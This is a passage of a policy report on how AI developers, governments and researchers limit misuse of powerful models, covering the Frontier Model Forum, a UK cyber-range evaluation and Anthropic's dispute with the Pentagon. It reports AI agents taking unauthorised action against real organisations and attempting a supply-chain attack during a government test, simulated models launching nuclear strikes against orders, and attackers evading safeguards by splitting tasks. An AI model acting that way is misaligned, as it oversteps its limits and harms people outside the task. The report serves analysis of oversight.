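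Some evidence suggests that giving defenders early access to a model helps them. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic first shared Mythos, grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries by June. Organisations with early access reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is repaired, but early access gives organisations a chance to repair flaws before attackers find them.

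Boehm thinks that access for only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle" for the industry, and that defenders everywhere need the same tools as attackers. Anthropic has partly met this need by letting business customers outside the verification programme use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and tracks the repairs. Selling a strong model inside a narrow tool is a sensible compromise, because customers get much of the benefit without unrestricted use of the model.

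Restricting access to Mythos may also withhold less capability than the model's reputation suggests. In Anthropic's own test on 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent. Opus 5.5, which is cheaper and more widely available, rediscovered 81.3 per cent with its safeguards disabled. On this task, at least, the safeguards on Opus therefore matter nearly as much as the restrictions on Mythos.

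Verified access fails if an applicant lies, an approved employee turns to crime or someone steals a password. It also lets a private company decide which hospitals, banks and governments get the best defence.

### Monitoring, bans and threat reports

Developers can watch how people use a model, limit the number of requests, ask for identification and close accounts that break their usage policy. To do this, they need to see the conversations. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect new kinds of attack. Paying users of its earlier models could opt out of having their data kept, and some regulated industries have to, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Anthropic says it won't train models on the data and will delete it after 30 days. The policy is still a problem for a hospital or law firm with confidential files.

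Companies told Boulanin and colleagues that their measures had let them detect or quickly stop many forms of misuse. The companies publish some of these cases in threat reports. Anthropic's August 2025 report included the extortion campaign run with Claude, which targeted at least 17 organisations.

Three months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed another operation to a Chinese state-backed group. The attackers used Claude against about 30 targets and got into a few of them. They pretended to be security testers and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

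Such figures show that serious misuse happens and that monitoring catches some of it, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many operations the company missed. A company that bans more accounts than the year before may have more attackers among its users or better detection. The 80 to 90 per cent figure describes how the attackers divided the work, and they might have achieved much the same with ordinary hacking tools and more staff.

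It is also unclear whether a banned group gives up, opens an account under another name or moves to a model that nobody monitors. Threat reports would be more informative if companies consistently published how long each operation ran before they noticed it and whether the first warning came from their own systems or from a victim.

### Robots and drones

Makers of physical products have some different options. Drone makers, for example, can use geofencing software, which compares a drone's position with a map of protected or sensitive areas and prevents the drone from entering them. This works well against careless pilots, but it protects only the places on the map, and a skilled user may be able to replace the software.

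Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs, has developed ways to detect that someone has armed one of its robots or fired a weapon from it, or that there is gunfire nearby. The company can then take action against the customer. In an essay in the same UN series as Ovink's, the roboticist Ludovic Righetti and Vincent Boulanin recommend terms of use that let a supplier revoke access, refuse software updates or sue after misuse. They report that Boston Dynamics already does some of this. Refusing updates works best against a customer who needs years of support, and does very little to stop an armed group that wants to use a robot once.

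Boston Dynamics, the Chinese company Unitree and several other robot makers have also signed an open letter calling for regulation of the weaponisation of general-purpose robots. Righetti and Boulanin welcome this effort but consider it very narrow. They think misuse of open robotics research is probably more likely to cause harm than misuse of nuclear or biological research, because making a homemade robotic weapon takes far fewer resources.

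### What researchers can publish

Academics seldom sell a product, so their main decision is what to publish, and they may not notice that they are making one. Leonard Günzel, who works on underwater robots, started thinking about this decision when he overheard a colleague say that a project partner could just paint their yellow research robot grey and sell it to the military.

Researchers have more choices than publishing everything or nothing. The team with the search drones could publish its method and results but leave out the flight software. It could release a version that controls only simulated drones, or ask people who want the full code to identify themselves and explain what they need it for. It could also ask peer reviewers about possible misuse and check that its research partners won't pass the code on.

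The researchers who used AI to design toxic molecules published the general logic of their experiment, which was enough to warn other scientists, but withheld details. Others can't fully check a result without the details. An expert may also be able to work out what is missing, so withholding details is most useful against people with little training.

Universities give researchers little reason to guard against misuse of their work. Many large universities have a review board that can advise on misuse and export controls, but researchers usually have to approach it themselves, and junior ones reportedly often don't. Promotion depends on publishing, and researchers get no credit for holding back a paper. Biology has gone further than robotics in addressing misuse. BioRxiv and medRxiv, where biologists and medical researchers post papers before peer review, screen submissions for dangerous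 content. Righetti and Boulanin suggest that robotics adopt similar screening and that funders require a risk assessment before they pay for a project.

### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up most of its later control:

| Measure | While the developer hosts the model | After it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Can lead to a fix at any time | Can inform the decision to publish, but not repair copies |
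| Removal of training data | Remains in effect | Remains until someone retrains the model |
| Filters | Cover every request | Users can remove them |
| Verified access | The developer chooses its customers | Anyone can pass on a copy |
| Monitoring and bans | The developer can see misuse and close accounts | Cover only people who still use the developer's own service |

Some people remove the safeguards from open-weight models, producing "abliterated" models that no longer refuse requests. The campaign group Tech Against Terrorism tested how readily closed and open-weight models would help terrorists, and how much practical help they gave. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal from the US military academy at West Point, reports poor results overall and an almost complete absence of guardrails on abliterated models.

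Open models are also catching up. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If it stays at about half a year, an attacker whom Fable's filters stop today can expect to find similar abilities in an unprotected model by next summer. For cyberattacks, the safeguards on closed models mainly give defenders time to repair their software.

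The case for openness is nevertheless strong. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to a foreign company, and a researcher can examine the model in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow. Righetti and Boulanin think that losing access to open software and publications would be devastating for robotics. They also point out that open designs and cheap parts helped Ukrainians defend their country.

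Open and closed developers both have commercial interests in how models are released. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that demand for Kimi K3 exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity within days, and that publishing the weights would let other companies host it. In the same article, Dean Ball of OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, predicts that a world dominated by open weights could become "a dystopian hellscape". The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* is sceptical of closed developers that present open models as the danger and their own products as the defence.

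The argument that openness helps defenders is stronger for software than for biology. A company can often fix a software flaw within days of learning about it, but nobody can protect a population from a new pathogen that quickly. So a developer could reasonably publish a model that is good at finding software flaws but withhold one that gives real help with pathogens.

A developer can also wait before publishing a model's weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testers published their preliminary findings on 23 July, which left Moonshot four days to act on them. Waiting a few months would let outsiders test a model thoroughly while the developer could still fix it, though a competitor might overtake the developer in the meantime.

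### Small companies and universities

Most of these measures require the resources of a large company. The 1,000 hours that Anthropic reported for testing Fable 5 would take one person about half a year full-time, and people who can test a model for help with biological weapons are scarce and expensive. Small and medium-sized companies make up the largest part of Europe's AI industry, and they typically have little or no money for such measures. In a discussion with Boulanin and colleagues, representatives of these companies asked for checklists, self-assessments and simple ways to screen customers.

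Such tools would help with the most obvious risks. A ten-person company selling software that lets drones follow people could ask buyers who they are, look them up and refuse to sell if the answers don't make sense. But a checklist covers only dangers that someone has already thought of. A small developer of a specialised protein-design model may need a biosecurity expert for a few weeks, and is more likely to borrow one from a public institute or another company than to hire one.

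Universities could close part of the gap by training the engineers whom these companies will hire. New York University, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn have tried to include ethics and responsible innovation in technical education, but Boulanin and colleagues found that they were exceptions. Teaching materials from civil society are mostly in English and rarely cover peace and security issues other than weapons. A supervisor can still help by setting aside just an hour for students to work out how someone could misuse their project, while they can still change the design.

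## How can developers work with each other, governments and the UN?

Developers can warn each other about attacks and dangerous abilities, let government institutes test their models, and help design ways to check compliance with an arms-control agreement. If one developer bans a group for using its model to hack, the group can move to a competitor, which may not recognise the danger without a warning.

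### What companies tell each other

The main channel for such warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta are now members too. In March 2025 the member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share three types of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes:

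- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and ways to corrupt training data
- threats to the models themselves, including who is trying to steal or manipulate them and how
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with CBRN weapons, offensive hacking and acting autonomously

A company may use information it receives from other developers only for safety and security. Suppose Anthropic discovers a prompt that makes chatbots explain how to grow a pathogen. It can send the prompt to OpenAI, which can test it on its own models and train a filter to catch it. OpenAI may not use the prompt simply to improve its products.

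Frontier Model Forum members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They have also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and hacking questions that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. The Forum reports concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't name an attack that the sharing stopped, so outsiders can't judge how much difference the sharing has made.

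All six members are American. Mistral AI, xAI and the Chinese developers are outside the agreement. Their absence is most serious for open-weight models, because a banned attacker may well turn to such models. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies and is exploring how to share with governments.

The public learns much less than the members do. Company representatives told Boulanin and colleagues that they preferred to share details of their tests and safeguards only with other companies and government institutes, because attackers could exploit anything published. Companies also worry that regulators, competitors or plaintiffs will use what they disclose against them.

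The worry about attackers is a good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but a weak reason for a company to withhold how many jailbreaks it found or how long it took to fix them. Canada's AI safety institute has sensibly proposed that people who test models publish the purpose and method of a test but hold back sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the proposal.

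### Competition law

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Telling other developers about a jailbreak carries little legal risk because it doesn't limit anyone's output. An agreement by several developers to delay their next models for six months would be much riskier, even if their only motive was safety. An agreement that no member will release a model above a shared threshold falls somewhere in between. The Forum has set up legal procedures to keep its exchanges within the law.

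On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

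The subscribers would have to show that competitors agreed with each other to slow down AI, and saying in public that AI should slow down is not such an agreement. But even a weak lawsuit can lead company lawyers to advise against a meeting that would have been legal.

In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems better for sharing information, because an exemption could also protect deals that keep smaller competitors out. Guidance would do less for a joint pause, because private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what regulators advise. A pause would be legally safer if a government required it of every developer, so that the companies didn't have to agree on anything.

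### A government test from start to finish

Government institutes can use classified knowledge in their tests and have no product to sell. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a good example in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Zero Energy simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

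The network has separate sections for office work, management and research, each with its own accounts and permissions, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Each model started on a computer with hacking tools and a connection to the network but no login. Its goal was to recover the scrambled form of the password for the main administrator account in the research section. AISI gave it no other information and, unlike in earlier tests, had not planted a route for it to find.

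| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two successful models did original security research. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

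Several conditions limit what this says about real attacks:

- AISI had the models' safeguards against hacking switched off.
- A router error let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could skip the outward-facing computers that an attacker would normally have to break into first. The test therefore says little about whether they could have got in from outside.
- The network had automatic protection but no security staff. A competent team might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack.
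- AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and didn't use cloud services, as most organisations now do.

However, Zero Energy also had none of the neglected old machines that make real networks easier to attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The model could also have done better with a larger budget or a human guiding it.

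The evidence of rapid progress is stronger than the evidence about any particular company's network. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so the easier start probably doesn't explain the whole result. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur says AISI plans to run the next version from one starting position inside the network and one outside. That should settle much of the remaining doubt.

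### How a test can inform a decision

AISI gave the findings to the British prime minister before publishing them. The day before publication, the prime minister said it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

The NCSC used the result to give more specific advice. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. He told organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier and to fix security flaws within hours instead of days. He expects open-weight models to reach similar abilities during 2027. That estimate may be the most useful part of the advice for a hospital or a bank, because it gives a rough deadline for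 replacing old systems.

The result is relevant to developers' safety frameworks. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing this ability directly. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model, and it expanded the testing of its safeguards.

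But a test with the safeguards off can only show how much depends on them, so before releasing such a model, a company also needs testers who try to get past the safeguards. OpenAI says that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version has stricter protections, with an extra security review for customers who want wider access. AISI published its findings about two weeks after the model went on sale, too late for customers to consider them at launch. AISI's collaborations with OpenAI and Anthropic are voluntary, so it relies on the companies' consent.

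Government testers can also cause the harm they are looking for. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. AISI has since tightened its security, and it ran Zero Energy without an internet connection. Institutes that want companies to contain their models have to meet the same standard.

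### The international network of institutes

AISI coordinates a network of institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members founded the network in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

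The new name describes the work fairly well. When the members met in Seoul in July 2026, they had just completed their first guide to good practice for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose a test, how to get a model's best performance, and which settings and records make two sets of results comparable. Settings matter because a model that gets twice as long to work on a problem may look much more dangerous, and a government could mistake that for a difference between two models. The members will concentrate on AI agents next.

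The network's members have also tested agents together, in a 2025 exercise that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The network shares methods, but companies and national authorities still make the decisions about releasing models.

The network's members don't all want the same thing from it. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, wrote that the American institute would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced its own framework for evaluating frontier models but is not releasing it publicly. There may be good security reasons for this, but other institutes will find it harder to compare their results with American ones if they can't see the method. China is not a member of the network.

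### Six ways to build confidence

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and gave each other notice of missile launches. Such confidence-building measures need little trust at the start, so rivals can adopt them long before they agree on a treaty. Reddie, Shoker and Walker (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, summarise six measures for large AI models that came out of a workshop with people from companies, governments and universities. Three years later, the position is roughly this:

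| Measure | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | The United States and China are reportedly setting one up |
| Incident sharing | The Frontier Model Forum, public databases and some legal reporting duties; the Paris Call repository is still a plan |
| System cards, which describe a model's uses, limits and test results | Common among large developers; California requires a report with each new frontier model |
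| Watermarks and other marks of origin | In partial use |
| Joint red-teaming and crisis exercises | Joint tests by companies and allied institutes |
| Shared test data and evaluations | Open-source tools from AISI and others; the Forum's members share sensitive material privately |

Most of the progress has been among allies or among American companies. That is useful, but the original purpose was to stop rivals from misreading each other, and the hotline, the measure best suited to this, is the least developed. Workshop participants warned that a hotline would work only if both governments took AI's risks seriously and valued talking in a crisis.

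Developers can also make hotlines between governments more useful by building logs that a foreign expert could read without learning how the whole system works. Suppose one country's automated system damages another country's power grid, and the first government calls to say that it was an accident. If the developer kept records of the model's instructions and actions, that government can give the other evidence rather than only an assurance.

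People still disagree about what counts as an AI incident, a problem the workshop identified in 2023, and this makes incident sharing harder. In 2023, watermarking methods worked mainly for images and people could tamper with the watermarks, so a missing watermark was poor evidence that a recording was real. System cards are easier to produce, but each company decides how informative to make them.

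### Checking an arms-control agreement

Arms control goes further than confidence-building because it limits what a state may build or use. Each side therefore wants proof that the other complies. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argue that diplomats can't develop methods for proving compliance without AI researchers.

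They give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart without dismantling them, using a device that measured the neutrons coming from the warheads.

Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a neural network do, but their methods don't yet give conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

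Suppose two states agree that their armed drones will attack only after a person has approved each target. Inspectors might check this in four steps:

1. The states define approval. They have to decide, for example, whether one click may cover fifty targets.
2. They settle what inspectors may see. The model's weights, code, training data and logs could all help, but a rival with the weights could copy the model or search for ways to fool it.
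3. The inspectors run the software on a computer that both states trust. The computer reveals only whether the software passed the agreed tests.
4. The inspectors calculate a digital fingerprint of the tested software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Later they compare it with the fingerprint of the software on drones in service.

Digital fingerprints are an established technique, but the trusted computer is harder to provide because each state will suspect the other of tampering with it. Fujimoto and Benz say it would be an unprecedented technical and diplomatic challenge to build a system that every participating state would accept. Even with such a system, a state could load different software onto the drone after the inspectors had left. Researchers would need to find a way for the drone itself to prove what software it is running, without revealing this to an enemy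 in battle.

Another approach is to monitor computing power, which is easier to measure than intentions. Fujimoto and Benz propose tamper-resistant equipment that would record how much computing power states use to develop military AI. They suspect that computing power is a better indicator of danger in military AI than in AI generally, and want researchers to test this.

Inspecting data centres may not work for AI in drones, because a model that recognises armoured vehicles needs far less computing power than a chatbot. It might work better for large planning systems, if inspectors could tell military training from civilian training in the same data centre.

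Fujimoto and Benz also cite simulations in which language models playing national leaders escalated conflicts. In some, the models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. They conclude that no arms-control agreement could realistically be enforced if governments used such models to help make decisions. This goes too far, because inspectors can count missiles whatever software the president uses for advice, and governments can keep a model away from the launch system. Still, there is no reliable way to verify that an advanced model won't push its users towards escalation.

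Some critics of arms control object that inspections expose weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Fujimoto and Benz take this seriously, and also concede that the Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. The convention still has no inspectors, partly because so many countries and companies do biological research. Software is even easier to hide than biological research, and it changes faster. The political timing is also poor, since New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

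They accept that it may be too early for AI arms control and recommend confidence-building measures in the meantime. Researchers could still start developing verification tools now, because the work will take years and the tools would be useful even without a treaty. For example, an army that buys a closed model needs a way to test it without learning the developer's secrets.

### Industry at the UN and REAIM

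Companies can speak at the REAIM summits and at the UN's Global Dialogue on civilian AI, but states make the decisions. Microsoft was the only company whose views on military AI appeared in the Secretary-General's 2025 report, though UNODA and SIPRI reached more companies through six closed-door roundtables between 2022 and 2025. The dialogue due to follow the June 2026 informal exchange could give companies another chance to contribute.

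Diplomats need some of engineers' technical knowledge to write workable rules. For example, a rule that requires a new legal review after every "significant" change to a weapon's software will work only if its drafters know how often developers retrain a model and which changes affect its choice of targets. Companies can also tell diplomats whether a proposed record-keeping requirement or switch-off function is feasible, and what it would cost.

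Developers also have an interest in which incidents must be reported. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recommended that governments define reportable incidents narrowly, with input from the companies that would have to report them, and leave near misses mainly to voluntary sharing. It argued that too many reports would hide the important ones, and that companies would share less if a voluntary warning triggered a legal duty. Both arguments are reasonable, but the proposal would also reduce what regulators learn about the Forum's members.

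The attack on Hugging Face two months later shows the risk of relying on voluntary channels. OpenAI had early signs of trouble in May and June, and under the Forum's approach these could easily have stayed in such channels. A regulator that received them might have asked OpenAI to stop the tests before the models attacked anyone.

Companies can influence less formal proposals too. Sarah Shoker was at OpenAI when she led the paper on confidence-building measures, and all six measures in it are voluntary. Such measures can still be useful, since rivals often have to start with voluntary steps. But large developers can also favour rules they already follow and smaller competitors can't afford, or offer a voluntary code in the hope of avoiding a law.

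Meeting organisers can limit this risk by publishing companies' submissions, asking speakers to disclose who pays them, and keeping companies out of the final drafting. They should also invite small firms and people from countries where armies are already using these weapons. Academic researchers can check what companies tell diplomats. Fujimoto and Benz point to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists worked to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in international politics. AI researchers could do something similar, though those who depend on companies for funding or computing power would have to disclose that support.

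## What happens when a developer refuses a military use?

In the best-known cases, the armed forces found another supplier. Google gave up Project Maven in 2018, and Palantir took it over. In 2026 Anthropic refused to allow two uses of Claude, and the US government responded by shutting the company out of defence work. Two courts have reached conflicting rulings on that response under different laws.

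### The contract and the two refused uses

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts neither side disputes. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

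The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, under a looser usage policy than the public one. By January 2026 the policy allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The policy was a contract term that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it relied on the Pentagon to comply.

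In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months.

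Anthropic set the limit on weapons because Claude could not yet do the job reliably, and a mistake could have grave consequences. It set the limit on surveillance partly because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and partly because existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency may lawfully hold far more records than its analysts could ever read, but a language model could read them all and build a profile of each person. A better model could remove the objection on weapons but not the objection about the law.

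On 26 February 2026, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote on X that the department wanted neither use. If that is right, the two sides were arguing mainly about who sets the limits.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential.

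Amodei announced on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Events then moved quickly:

1. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon.
2. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also said that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic.
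3. On 2 March, Michael signed a four-page risk assessment. The next day, Hegseth made formal designations under two procurement laws.
4. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".
5. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.
6. On 9 March, Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each designation.

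The government had never before publicly designated an American company under these laws, according to a Reuters report published by Newsmax as *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

### Claude stayed in use

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after the two announcements. Hegseth had told Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, so US forces went to war with Claude still in Maven. Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by forbidding contractors to use Claude while requiring the company to keep providing it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Cutting off a tool during a war has its own risks, which could justify a gradual removal, but the delay suggests that the Pentagon did not expect sabotage any time soon.

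Michael also complained in his assessment that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active operations. The complaint turned out to be about one executive's comment to a software vendor. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

It is unclear how far the removal went. The Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts, but government lawyers argued in court filings over the summer that Anthropic had not yet lost them. Meanwhile, parts of the government were adopting Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. Lin cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

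### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. Hegseth had made it under Section 3252, which Congress passed to protect military systems from infiltration. The law requires a risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a system, add harmful functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as covering covert, hostile acts, so a company that openly insists on a contract term does not fit the definition.

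The technical evidence also weakened the government's case. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic's staff testified that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government offered no contrary evidence. Its lawyers then argued that the real danger was a future version that Anthropic had secretly "poisoned", but they had no evidence that the company planned this.

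Lin also found procedural failures. The law requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters did not discuss any. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating the contract.

In her broader constitutional findings, she held that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism protected by the First Amendment and had given it no chance to respond before the designation. Michael's memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

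Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling doesn't oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude, and the Pentagon can end its contracts by ordinary means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation because it did not want judges to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

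This designation rests on Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing. Under this law, the risk can come from "any person" and includes the possibility that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude not to perform certain tasks, and considered the company's motive irrelevant.

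The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time. It doubted that the designation had done Anthropic much harm, because the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion.

Henderson argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". Otherwise, she warned, the government could blacklist any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes. The National Law Review's lawyers give the example of a software company that could count as a supply-chain risk because it can suspend a customer for not paying. The law still requires the secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security, but this requirement does little to limit him if judges defer to him as readily as they did here.

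### Why the rulings differ

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No, because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly |

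The disagreement about motive arises because the two laws are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's part.

The last two rows conflict. The D.C. Circuit judges noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits. Lin gave more weight to Trump's and Hegseth's announcements of the measures, in which they attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology. The D.C. Circuit's account explains well why the relationship broke down, but Lin's better explains why the government went much further than cancelling a contract. Lin also reviewed more measures, including the attempted ban on all commercial dealings, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under Section 4713.

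The two courts also focused on different ways of controlling a model. Lin's technical findings mostly concern whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, while the appeals court looked at what Anthropic had built into Claude beforehand. Both can be right, since a model that has learned to refuse a task may keep refusing it without further action by its developer.

For now, both rulings apply. Contractors must still keep Claude out of the Pentagon work that the surviving designation covers, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*. They may do other business with Anthropic, though it is hard to say whether a contractor's payroll software counts as covered work. The law behind the surviving designation could also be used to extend the exclusion to civilian agencies after a review, Newsmax reports.

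Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant one because since 2018 it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The government's appeal against Lin's temporary order was still pending in October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

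### The best case for each side

Anthropic's best argument is about reliability. A developer knows how its model fails, and it is normal for a manufacturer to refuse to supply a product for a use it considers unsafe. The Pentagon had worked under the same two limits since it began using Claude, and, outside the talks about them, Anthropic heard only praise from its government customers. If the Pentagon found the limits unacceptable, it could have bought from another company. Lawfare argues that the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to stop using a vendor.

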